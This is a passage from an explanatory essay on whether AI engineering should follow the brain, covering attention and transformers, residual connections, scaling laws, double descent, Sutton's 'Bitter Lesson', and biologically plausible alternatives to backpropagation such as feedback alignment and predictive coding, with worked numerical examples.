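The argument depends heavily on engineers being able to test many designs. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible designs are good, and a biological rule excludes 900 without regard to quality, leaving about one good design. An engineer who could have tested all 1,000 loses about nine good designs, but one who can run only 50 tests finds just as many on average as without the rule, because one design in a hundred is good either way. If the rule instead keeps five of the ten good designs among the remaining 100, 50 tests will find 2.5 good designs on average instead of 0.5. Hassabis and colleagues had something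 like this last case in mind when they recommended studying the brain.

An engineer can test whether a component of a small network matters by deleting it, retraining the network overnight and comparing the results. Neuroscientists can't run the same test on a cortex. Timothy Nguyen adds in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that AI experiments consist of code, data and models, so other researchers can copy them and quickly confirm or refute a result.

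Nobody tests 1,000 designs of a large model, because training each one takes so much computation. Thomas Woodside, a writer on AI safety, reports that the 2012 image classifier AlexNet took 470 petaFLOPs to train (one petaFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations) and could be trained on a single PC. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took more than 200 million petaFLOPs, over 400,000 times as much, and cost several million dollars. Engineers instead test small versions and hope that the ranking holds for large ones.

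### Attention and the transformer

The transformer began as a solution to a problem in translation. In 2014, translation programs used a recurrent network to read a sentence word by word, compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and wrote the translation from that list. The list was too short to hold all the information in a long sentence. In *The promise of NeuroAI*, Murray recounts how computer scientists let the program return to the original words and weigh them again for each word of the translation, a method they called attention. Neuroscientists had proposed an attention-like mechanism for vision in 1998, but according to Murray, the translation researchers did not draw on it.

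Three years later, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and threw out the recurrence. In their design each token is a list of numbers, a vector. The network multiplies it by three learned matrices to produce three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A large dot product means that the second token is relevant to the first. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

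$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In "The cat slept because it was tired", suppose the token "it" has scores of 2 with "cat", 1 with "slept" and 0 with "because", and leave the other words aside. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for "it" is the sum of the three tokens' value vectors in those proportions, so it consists mostly of information about the cat.

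Larger models do worse if attention scores aren't divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With $d_k = 64$, as in the original transformer, scores typically differ from zero by about 8. A token whose score is 8 higher than another's gets almost 3,000 times as much weight, so one token gets nearly all the weight and the softmax's gradient almost disappears. Dividing by 8 brings the scores back to a typical size of 1. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they "suspect" this is why the scaling helps.

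Each layer runs several attention steps, called heads, side by side. The original had eight, each with its own matrices, so that different heads could pick up different relations between words. Attention alone ignores word order, since shuffling the tokens would only shuffle the outputs, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token to mark its position. They also tried letting the network learn the position markers, and the results were nearly identical. According to a note on contributions, one team member tested "countless model variants".

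Removing recurrence made networks faster. A recurrent network has to finish word 99 before it can start on word 100, so a sentence of $n$ words takes $n$ steps, and information from the first word has to persist through all of them to affect the last. An attention layer connects every pair of words directly and processes all the words at once, which suits graphics chips. However, the number of operations grows with $n^2 d$, where $d$ is the length of each token's vector, compared with $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer. With $d = 512$, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a sentence of 50 tokens, but almost 200 times as many for a document of 100,000 tokens.

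On a standard test of translation from English into German, the larger of the two transformers scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, had scored 26.4 and used more than three times as much computation in training. The smaller transformer also beat that system, after training for 12 hours on eight chips.

In an essay in The Transmitter, Buonomano lists other ways transformers differ from brains, besides multiplying activities by activities. Transformers have no recurrent connections and carry no internal state from one time step to the next. They also have no working memory, so a chatbot can keep track of a conversation only because its program keeps feeding the whole growing text back into the transformer. Transformers have only labels for the order of their inputs, whereas a brain registers time through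 its changing activity. Buonomano gives the example of "Wait 10 seconds before telling me the capital of Canada", a request ChatGPT could not follow without calling on another program. He adds that transformers lack attention in the psychologist's sense, which means selecting information according to expectations or will.

The contrast is sharpest within a single pass through the network. Across passes, a language model does have a loop, because it feeds each token it writes back in as input, but the loop runs through the text and not through the network's internal activity. Still, nobody would have arrived at this design by asking how cortex handles a sentence, and a rule that networks must be recurrent because brains are would have excluded it. Murray also argues that engineers had stuck to recurrence partly because they were following the brain's example. That is harder to establish, since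 reading words in order is an obvious way to process a sentence even without neuroscience.

### Residual connections and normalisation

The transformer also depends on two less famous inventions that make it possible to train networks with many layers.

More layers ought never to hurt. A network of 56 layers could copy a good one of 20 layers and have the other 36 pass their input along unchanged. But Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), found that a plain 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the images used to train it. Their remedy was to add each block's input to its output:

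$$y = x + F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $F$ is what the block's layers compute. A block that should pass its input through unchanged now only has to make $F(x)$ zero, which is easy to learn. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, going from 18 to 34 layers raised a plain network's error rate from 27.9% to 28.5%. With these residual connections, the same increase in depth lowered the error rate from 27.9% to 25.0%. The team then trained networks of 152 layers.

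Residual connections also help the error signal travel back through the network. If each of 50 layers multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only about half a percent of it reaches the first layer. This is the vanishing gradient problem. In a residual block the multiplier is $1 + F'(x)$, so the signal still gets through when $F'(x)$ is tiny. Engineers agreed that residual connections worked before they agreed on why. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes residual connections in the transformer as keeping gradients from vanishing, as gates did in recurrent networks. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients explained their result, since their plain networks already included a technique that kept signals at a healthy size.

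That device was normalisation. As a network trains, the numbers in its layers can drift to very different scales, and a learning rate that suits one layer is then too large or too small for the next. The transformer uses layer normalisation, which rescales the vector for each token:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_i$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned. With $\gamma_i = 1$ and $\beta_i = 0$, the vector (2, 4, 6, 8) becomes roughly (−1.3, −0.4, 0.4, 1.3), and so does (200, 400, 600, 800). Later layers therefore receive inputs of a steady size whatever happens earlier on.

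The original transformer normalised after each addition, giving $\text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x))$, where a sublayer is an attention step or a small ordinary network. It also needed a warm-up of 4,000 steps, in which the learning rate rose slowly from near zero. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong et al., 2020) showed that normalising after the addition makes gradients near the output large at the start of training, so a high learning rate at that stage makes training unstable. Normalising before the sublayer removes the problem, and most later language models do this.

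### Scaling laws

Engineers also discovered regularities in how networks improve with size, and these come closest to what a physicist would call a law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

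$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting these numbers in gives

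$$L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94$$

after rounding. A loss of 1.94 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The terms also show where the next improvement should come from. Doubling the model would lower the loss by about 0.017, and doubling the text by about 0.029.

The paper corrected a law from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded that a tenfold increase in computation should go mostly into a larger model, about 5.5 times as large, with only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that laboratories had been building models too big for their data, and recommended growing model and text equally, by about 3.2 times each. Chinchilla, trained that way, outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same amount of computation.

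In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from the Chinchilla paper's graphs but could not reproduce its fit. Margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs. Refitting the data gave $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $a = 0.35$ and $b = 0.37$. With the unrounded values, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, almost unchanged, but the part due to limited text falls by half, from 0.16 to 0.08. Doubling the model and doubling the text now help almost equally, which fits the advice to grow both together better than the original constants did.

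The formula's constants vary too much for it to be a law of nature, but it is useful. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Engineers can therefore compare designs at small sizes and extrapolate, which partly supports the argument for freedom where it would otherwise fail, for large models. But engineers cannot tell from the prediction at what loss a model will be able to write a working program, and a design that falls behind at small sizes may catch up at large ones.

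### Double descent

Statistics textbooks used to warn against models with too many adjustable numbers. A small model misses the pattern, a medium one catches it, and a large one memorises the examples, errors included, and does badly on new ones. On this view, error on new examples should fall and then rise as the model grows.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues tested the warning by training residual networks of many widths to sort small photographs into ten classes, after deliberately giving 15% of the training images a wrong label. As width increased, error on new images fell and then rose, just as the textbooks predicted. It peaked at about the width where a network could first fit nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones. Beyond that width, error fell again and kept falling up to the widest networks they tried. For some networks, training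 on four times as many examples made performance worse, because the larger set moved the peak to networks of that size.

Theorists have explained the peak mathematically for linear models. A model at the threshold can fit the training data in only one way, which has to bend sharply around every wrong label. A much larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to settle on a smooth one. Woodside writes that people have speculated about the reason but nobody really knows, which is too pessimistic for simple cases. It is less clear how far the explanation applies to language models.

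The textbook warning was also a constraint, and it was better founded than most biological constraints because it came from a mature theory and decades of practice. Engineers who followed it would have stopped at the first dip.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, who helped create temporal-difference learning, gave the best-known defence of leaving prior ideas out. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that use ever more computation. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. The same pattern followed in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers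 discarded hand-made descriptions of edges and shapes.

He explains the pattern by the falling cost of computation. Available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so building in knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and therefore argues that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them, chiefly search and learning.

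This is only partly an argument against neuroscience. Sutton criticizes reliance on people's beliefs about what they know and "how we think we think". A learning rule that biologists found at the synapse would be a method for discovering things, which is what he wants engineers to build. His vision example also supports his argument less clearly than the others do. He acknowledges that modern networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and convolution is an assumption that designers built in, drawing partly on research into the cat's visual cortex. His four cases are striking, but he chose them himself, so they don't show how often built-in knowledge has helped.

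Sutton does not see the essay as a justification for large language models, though many people have read it that way. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he granted that language models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for such learning, given that models trained further by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that nothing rules this out in principle, but that in practice researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach. He considered mathematics a special case, closer to planning with known rules than to learning how the world behaves.

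In 2026 Richard Sutton left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and his former student Khurram Javed set out their plan in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. By then Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they grew by absorbing the internet, and the internet is finite. He also objected that their weights do not change while people use them. The algorithm he proposes, continual backprop, runs ordinary backpropagation but keeps adding new units with random weights, since a standard network gets its randomness only at the start and gradually uses it up. Each weight would also have its own learning rate, mostly tiny, so that new examples do not overwrite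 old knowledge. Javed admits that the full goal, a trillion weights on 20 watts, is impossible with current technology.

Asked about babies and animals, Sutton said he takes "inspiration but not constraint from animal learning". He still draws a good deal from animals, arguing that none learns from examples of how to twitch its muscles, and that learning from correct answers therefore cannot be the foundation of intelligence. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he similarly advised looking for the basic principles of intelligence without being misled by the particular details of our own minds.

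So far the systems he criticises have kept improving. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. In September, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 agents running on its Claude models had made a discovery in molecular biology, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026). These results count against the idea that human text is a bad place to start, at least in mathematics and software. They don't show whether a system that learned throughout its life would do better.

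Outsiders do not know exactly how these models are designed. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for giving "no further details about the architecture" in its GPT-4 report, and the leading American laboratories have published little about their architectures since. Several Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and designs, which are modified transformers.

### Alchemy or engineering?

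A collection of techniques that work does not yet amount to knowledge. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, made this complaint in 2017 while accepting an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, where he said machine learning had become a form of "alchemy". *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (Bownds, 2018) quotes the journalist Matthew Hutson's summary that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another. François Chollet, also at Google, spoke of "cargo-cult practices".

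One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a relative of layer normalisation that rescales each unit's activity across a batch of examples. Its inventors said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn, and many researchers repeated this explanation. The year after Rahimi's talk, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested it in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added random noise after the normalisation to make the inputs shift more, and the networks still trained about as well as before, which indicated that the method did not work by reducing the shift. They proposed instead that normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change.

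Yann LeCun replied to Rahimi at once in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, writing, "It's insulting, yes. But never mind that: It's wrong!" He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also argued that insisting on theory first is dangerous. It had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years, although they worked well, because nobody could prove that training would converge. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

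LeCun's history is a little one-sided. He includes radio because it preceded information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves more than 20 years before Heinrich Hertz produced any. Theory sometimes comes first, and it can show engineers where to look. LeCun's warning about the street light is stronger, and it also applies to biological plausibility. Researchers who reject a method because the brain could not run it make the same kind of mistake as those who reject it because nobody can prove a theorem about it. Both groups judge the method by something other than how well it works.

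Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their exchange suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches matter and speed people up, and said that the problem was not a lack of theory. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems", small enough for a newcomer to learn from, instead of reports about entire models. The alchemy charge has persisted. When chatbots became popular, VentureBeat reported that the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert had called AI alchemy, and LeCun again defended engineering.

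Nguyen offers a useful way to judge such knowledge, by asking what still holds when conditions change. An experiment may give the same result when someone else reruns it, yet the conclusion drawn from it may fail in a slightly different setting. He notes that researchers often have to revise their views on which design is best when they change or widen their experiments. Deep learning does have regularities that allow prediction, such as improvement with more computation. But they typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity applies to both a falling stone and the Moon.

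Some recipes fail this test. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes of weight. Several new optimisers had been reported to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice and a close relative of the optimiser used in the original transformer. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser with equal care, the best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Much of the reported speedup had come from comparing a carefully tuned new optimiser with a badly tuned AdamW.

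Even normalisation turned out to be dispensable. Jiachen Zhu and colleagues, including He and LeCun, noticed that layer normalisation in trained transformers acts much like an S-shaped curve, which leaves middling values nearly unchanged and squashes extreme ones. In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) they replaced it with such a curve, $\gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$, which uses no means or standard deviations. The new networks matched or beat the originals in most tests. Engineers had thought for a decade that deep networks needed normalisation, but apparently they needed only one of its effects, the squashing of extreme values.

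In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore propose a reason why loss falls so regularly with model size. A language model has to represent far more features of text than its vectors have entries, so the features overlap and interfere. The average squared overlap between two random directions in a space of $m$ dimensions is $1/m$, so doubling the model's width $m$ should halve the interference. In several families of public models, loss falls with width at about this rate.

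An explanation is most useful when it tells engineers what to change. At the end of 2025, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published *mHC*, a revision of the residual connection. Others had tried replacing the connection's single channel with several that mix through learned matrices, which improved results but made large models unstable. The DeepSeek team traced the instability to the loss of a route along which signals pass unchanged, the property that made residual connections work. In a model with 27 billion weights, the mixing could amplify a signal about 3,000 times. The team then applied a constraint from mathematics, requiring each matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that sum to 1, so that it could only average the channels. This made training stable and preserved the improvement in results.

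"Alchemy" is therefore too harsh a word for the field, though it fits some of its explanations. The effects, such as residual connections allowing deeper networks, have held up across thousands of laboratories and many kinds of data. The reasons given for them and the finer rankings of methods have held up much less well, but the argument from freedom only needs the effects to be reliable.

### Designs that nobody tried

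The argument lacks a comparison. Researchers exploring freely found the transformer, but no second field of equal size spent the same years and money on networks with dendrites or spikes. A brain-inspired design usually gets one research group and a small budget, yet it is compared with a transformer that thousands of people have tuned. If it performs worse, the design may be at fault, or it may have had less work put into it. The study of optimisers shows that careful tuning alone can determine which method performs better.

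The exploration was not especially free either. LeCun says the field ignored neural networks for over ten years while evidence for them accumulated. Sutton told Patel that AI is "subject to bandwagons and fashions". Researchers also prefer designs that suit the chips and software they already have. In terms of the earlier example, they mostly chose their 50 designs from those similar to the last success, rather than at random from the 1,000, and could have missed good designs that were very different.

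Recurrence may turn out to be an example of this. It fell out of favour within a few years of 2017, but Buonomano notes in The Transmitter that AI researchers are now re-examining it, partly because transformers consume so much energy. Newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba, often have no clear parallel in the brain either. Still, engineers who decided in 2018 that recurrence was a mistake copied from biology would have concluded too much.

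Nobody knows whether biological details such as spikes and dendrites are necessary or useless. Engineers therefore have reason to reject a rule that networks must include them, but not to leave ideas from the brain untested. Someone who took free exploration seriously would test more of those ideas.

Finally, the argument applies mainly to capability, because engineers can test capability quickly. A translation score, for example, takes minutes to measure. But a high score does not show whether the network translates the way a person does, so it is a poor guide for explaining the brain. Safety is even harder to test by trial and error, because a dangerous flaw may not appear until a system is in use and has already caused harm.

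## Can networks learn as well under the brain's limits on learning?

Learning rules offer the clearest test of how much a biological constraint hurts performance. Researchers can keep the network and the data fixed, replace backpropagation with a method that a brain might be able to run, and measure the loss in accuracy. They have done this for more than 30 years, on tasks ranging from recognizing handwritten digits to training language models with two billion weights.

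### Backpropagation by hand

A chain of two linear units is enough to show how backpropagation works. The first unit multiplies the input $x = 1$ by a weight $w_1 = 0.5$, giving a hidden activity of $h = 0.5$. The second multiplies $h$ by $w_2 = 2$, giving an output of $y = 1$. The target is 2, so the squared error is $L = (y-2)^2 = 1$.

Backpropagation starts at the output and works backward by the chain rule of calculus:

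1. The loss changes with the output at a rate of $2(y-2) = -2$, so raising the output would lower the loss.
2. The gradient for $w_2$ is this rate times the activity that $w_2$ multiplied: $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$.
3. The loss changes with the hidden activity at a rate of $-2 \times w_2 = -4$.
4. The gradient for $w_1$ is that rate times the input: $-4 \times 1 = -4$.

With a learning rate of 0.1, $w_1$ rises to 0.9 and $w_2$ to 2.1. The output becomes 1.89, and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.01.

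In a larger network each layer $l$ has a vector of such rates, $\delta_l$, and the same steps become

$$\delta_l = (W_{l+1}^{T}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot \phi'(a_l), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_l} = \delta_l\, h_{l-1}^{T}$$

Here $W_l$ holds the weights into layer $l$, $h_{l-1}$ is the activity of the previous layer, $a_l$ is layer $l$'s weighted sum, $\phi'$ is the slope of its nonlinearity, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

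Backpropagation is also efficient. One could estimate the gradient for $w_1$ by raising $w_1$ to 0.51 and running the network again. The loss would fall to 0.9604, giving a slope of −3.96, close to the correct value. But this takes one run per weight, so a network with a billion weights would need a billion runs. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in a single backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass.

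### Crick's objection

Francis Crick, who turned to neuroscience after his work on DNA, wrote in 1989 that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation", according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*. He and later critics raised several objections, and the chain of two units illustrates each one.

Step 3 multiplies the error by $w_2$, the strength of a synapse on the second unit, but that strength isn't available at the first unit. Axons carry spikes in one direction, so the error can't return through the same synapse. The cortex has many connections from later areas back to earlier ones, but these are separate synapses with their own strengths. Some process would have to keep each one as strong as the matching forward synapse. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

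The error also travels separately from the activity. The hidden unit has to receive the error of −4 without changing its activity of 0.5, because the gradients are correct only if the forward activities stay the same. But signals that reach a real neuron usually change how it fires.

Finally, the two phases need coordination. The network has to store $x$ and $h$ until the errors come back, and a new input must not overwrite them. In a deep network, the first layer has to wait for the error to pass through all the others.

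Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience adds that the brain has no teacher to tell each neuron in the motor cortex whether it should be on. This applies less to a network that learns to predict its next input, because that input, when it arrives, is the right answer.

### Feedback alignment

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues dealt with weight transport in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016) by sending the errors back through random weights that never change.

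Suppose the chain has a feedback weight of $B = 1$. Step 3 now gives $-2 \times 1 = -2$ instead of −4, so $w_1$ rises to 0.7 instead of 0.9, while $w_2$ rises to 2.1 as before. The output becomes 1.47, and the loss still falls, to 0.28, though less than before.

The random feedback weight could just as easily have been −1. Then $w_1$ moves the wrong way at first, and the loss climbs from 1 to about 17 in five steps. But once $w_1$ falls below zero, the hidden activity also becomes negative. The update for $w_2$ is proportional to that activity, so $w_2$ starts to fall. On the sixth step $w_2$ becomes negative, which gives it the same sign as the feedback weight and makes the feedback correct. By the eighth step the loss is down to 0.34 and still shrinking.

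The forward weights come into line with the feedback in larger networks for the same reason. Let $e$ be the vector of output errors and $B$ the feedback matrix. Each update to the first layer adds to the hidden activity $h$ a component proportional to $-Be$. The second layer's update is $-\eta\, e h^{T}$, so over time it contains a positive multiple of

$$e e^{T} B^{T}$$

Averaged over many examples, $ee^{T}$ stretches or shrinks directions but never reverses them. The forward weights therefore gain a component along $B^{T}$, as correct feedback requires. The match can be inexact because the loss still falls if the feedback points within 90 degrees of the true gradient. In a large network, random feedback starts out nearly at right angles to the true signal rather than directly opposed to it, so training usually avoids the difficult period that the single unit went through.

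A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer, through a separate random matrix for each, so the layers no longer have to wait for one another. Both versions are still open to the objection that errors travel separately from activity.

### Target propagation

Target propagation sends desired activities backward instead of errors. Each layer learns a return connection that approximately undoes the next layer's computation. In the chain, the second unit multiplies by 2, so the perfect return connection multiplies by 0.5. Multiplying the right answer, 2, by 0.5 gives the hidden unit a target of 1. Its activity is only 0.5, so learning raises $w_1$. When $w_1$ reaches 1, the output is 2.

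Learned inverses are imperfect, and Dong-Hyun Lee and colleagues proposed a correction in *Difference Target Propagation* (2015). They set the hidden target to

$$h + g(t) - g(y)$$

where $g$ is the return connection, $t$ the right answer and $y$ the actual output. If $g$ multiplies by 0.4, the target is $0.5 + 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.9$. When the output is already right, the last two terms cancel and the hidden unit stays as it is, however bad the inverse.

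This avoids weight transport, and the signal sent back is a level of activity, which neurons already send. But the input to many layers cannot be recovered from their output. A classifier, for example, reduces a photograph to a single label, and no return connection can recover from the label "dog" what the hidden layers' activity should have been for that particular photograph.

### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

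In predictive coding, the error changes the activity itself. Neuroscientists developed it as a theory of perception in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below. Researchers who train image classifiers usually reverse the direction, so that each layer's output serves as a prediction of the next layer's activity. The network has an energy, which adds up the squared errors of these predictions. For the chain it is

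$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - w_1 x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(y - w_2 h)^2$$

In an ordinary forward pass both terms are zero. During training, the experimenter holds $y$ at the right answer, 2, and lets $h$ move until the energy stops falling. $h$ settles at 0.9, which leaves errors of 0.4 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at the unit it feeds times the activity it carries, so $w_1$ rises in proportion to $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ and $w_2$ in proportion to $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Both weights move in the same direction as under backpropagation, but in somewhat different proportions.

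The weight changes are local, but the settling is less so. Each change in $h$ includes a term proportional to $w_2$ times the output error, so the feedback still uses the forward weight. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) therefore describes the weight updates as local to the neuron and the settling as local only to the layer. Settling also takes time. Beren Millidge, who has shown that such networks can closely approximate backpropagation's gradients, told Quanta Magazine that a brain would not have time to run 100 iterations before reacting to a leaping tiger.

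Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, works for any system that settles into a state of low energy. The system first settles freely. A small force of strength $\beta$ then nudges the output towards the right answer, and the system settles again. With $C$ for the squared error at the output and $F = E + \beta C$ for the total energy, the gradient for a weight $w$ is approximately

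$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\Big|_{\text{nudged}} - \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\Big|_{\text{free}}\right]$$

Each weight's derivative depends only on activity near that weight. In the chain, using the energy from predictive coding and $\beta = 0.01$, the method raises $w_1$ and $w_2$ in proportion to 3.64 and 0.98, compared with 4 and 1 for backpropagation. Comparing a state in which the output is nudged toward the answer with one in which it is nudged away gives 4.04 and 0.99. The network still has to keep its phases apart, but it runs the same process in each phase and needs no separate channel for errors.

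### The forward-forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, has no backward signal at all. The network makes one forward pass on real data and another on false data, such as an image of a 7 marked with the label 3. Each layer has a "goodness", for example the sum of its squared activities, and adjusts its own weights to make goodness high for real data and low for false data. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the loss for one layer as

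$$-\log \sigma(G^{+} - \theta) - \log \sigma(\theta - G^{-})$$

where $G^{+}$ and $G^{-}$ are the goodness for real and false data, $\theta$ is a threshold, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With a threshold of 2, a goodness of 3 for the real image and 1.5 for the false one, both are on the correct side. The layer still pushes them further apart, with strengths of 0.27 and 0.38.

Each layer can learn without the other layers' weights or errors, but it gets no feedback on whether its features are useful to later layers. To classify an image, the network also has to try every possible label and pick the one with the highest goodness. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, consider this search too wasteful for a brain.

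### From digits to ImageNet

Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton and Lillicrap, ran the best-known early comparison in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018). They trained networks by feedback alignment, several forms of target propagation, and backpropagation. They did not share weights between positions in an image, because a brain could not copy weights from one position to another. On MNIST (handwritten digits), feedback alignment and the better forms of target propagation came within about half a percentage point of backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), feedback alignment's error rate was about 5 percentage points higher than backpropagation's. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, feedback alignment misclassified about 93% of images, compared with 71% for backpropagation.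 Target propagation misclassified more than 98%, barely better than guessing.

Researchers soon found that much of the failure of feedback alignment came from feedback weights that didn't match the forward ones, and that a network could make them match without weight transport. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), Mohamed Akrout and colleagues introduced a "weight mirror", in which a layer occasionally sends out random noise and each feedback weight changes according to how strongly the noise and the next layer's response rise and fall together. In the chain, if $h$ is noise with a variance of 1, the average of $h \times y$ is the average of $2h^2$, which is 2, the value of $w_2$. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of the field, lists an error rate of 23.4% on ImageNet for a 50-layer network trained this way, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation.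 The network still sent errors separately and in a second phase, so the method removes only the objection about weight transport.

Fixed feedback works less well in deeper networks. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, compared direct feedback alignment, a fixed-feedback method, with backpropagation on CIFAR-10. Moving from a small four-layer network to a 32-layer residual network raised accuracy with backpropagation from 81.4% to 92.2%, but lowered it with direct feedback alignment from 71.6% to 60.6%.

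They blame the fixed matrix, which cannot reflect that the correct feedback to a layer depends on which later units are active for a given image. So they gave each layer a small helper network that learns to predict the answer from the layer's activity, and sent the error back through the helper. Accuracy in the 32-layer network rose to 81.5%. But the helpers learn by gradient descent through their own two layers, so the method brings back a little backpropagation at each layer.

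Predictive coding has improved more. It used to fail in deep networks because the error faded as it spread down from the output, so the early layers hardly learned. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reported results close to backpropagation's with 15 hidden layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) had each layer add up its past errors, so that a small error that persists has a growing effect. Their networks matched those trained with backpropagation at up to 128 layers.

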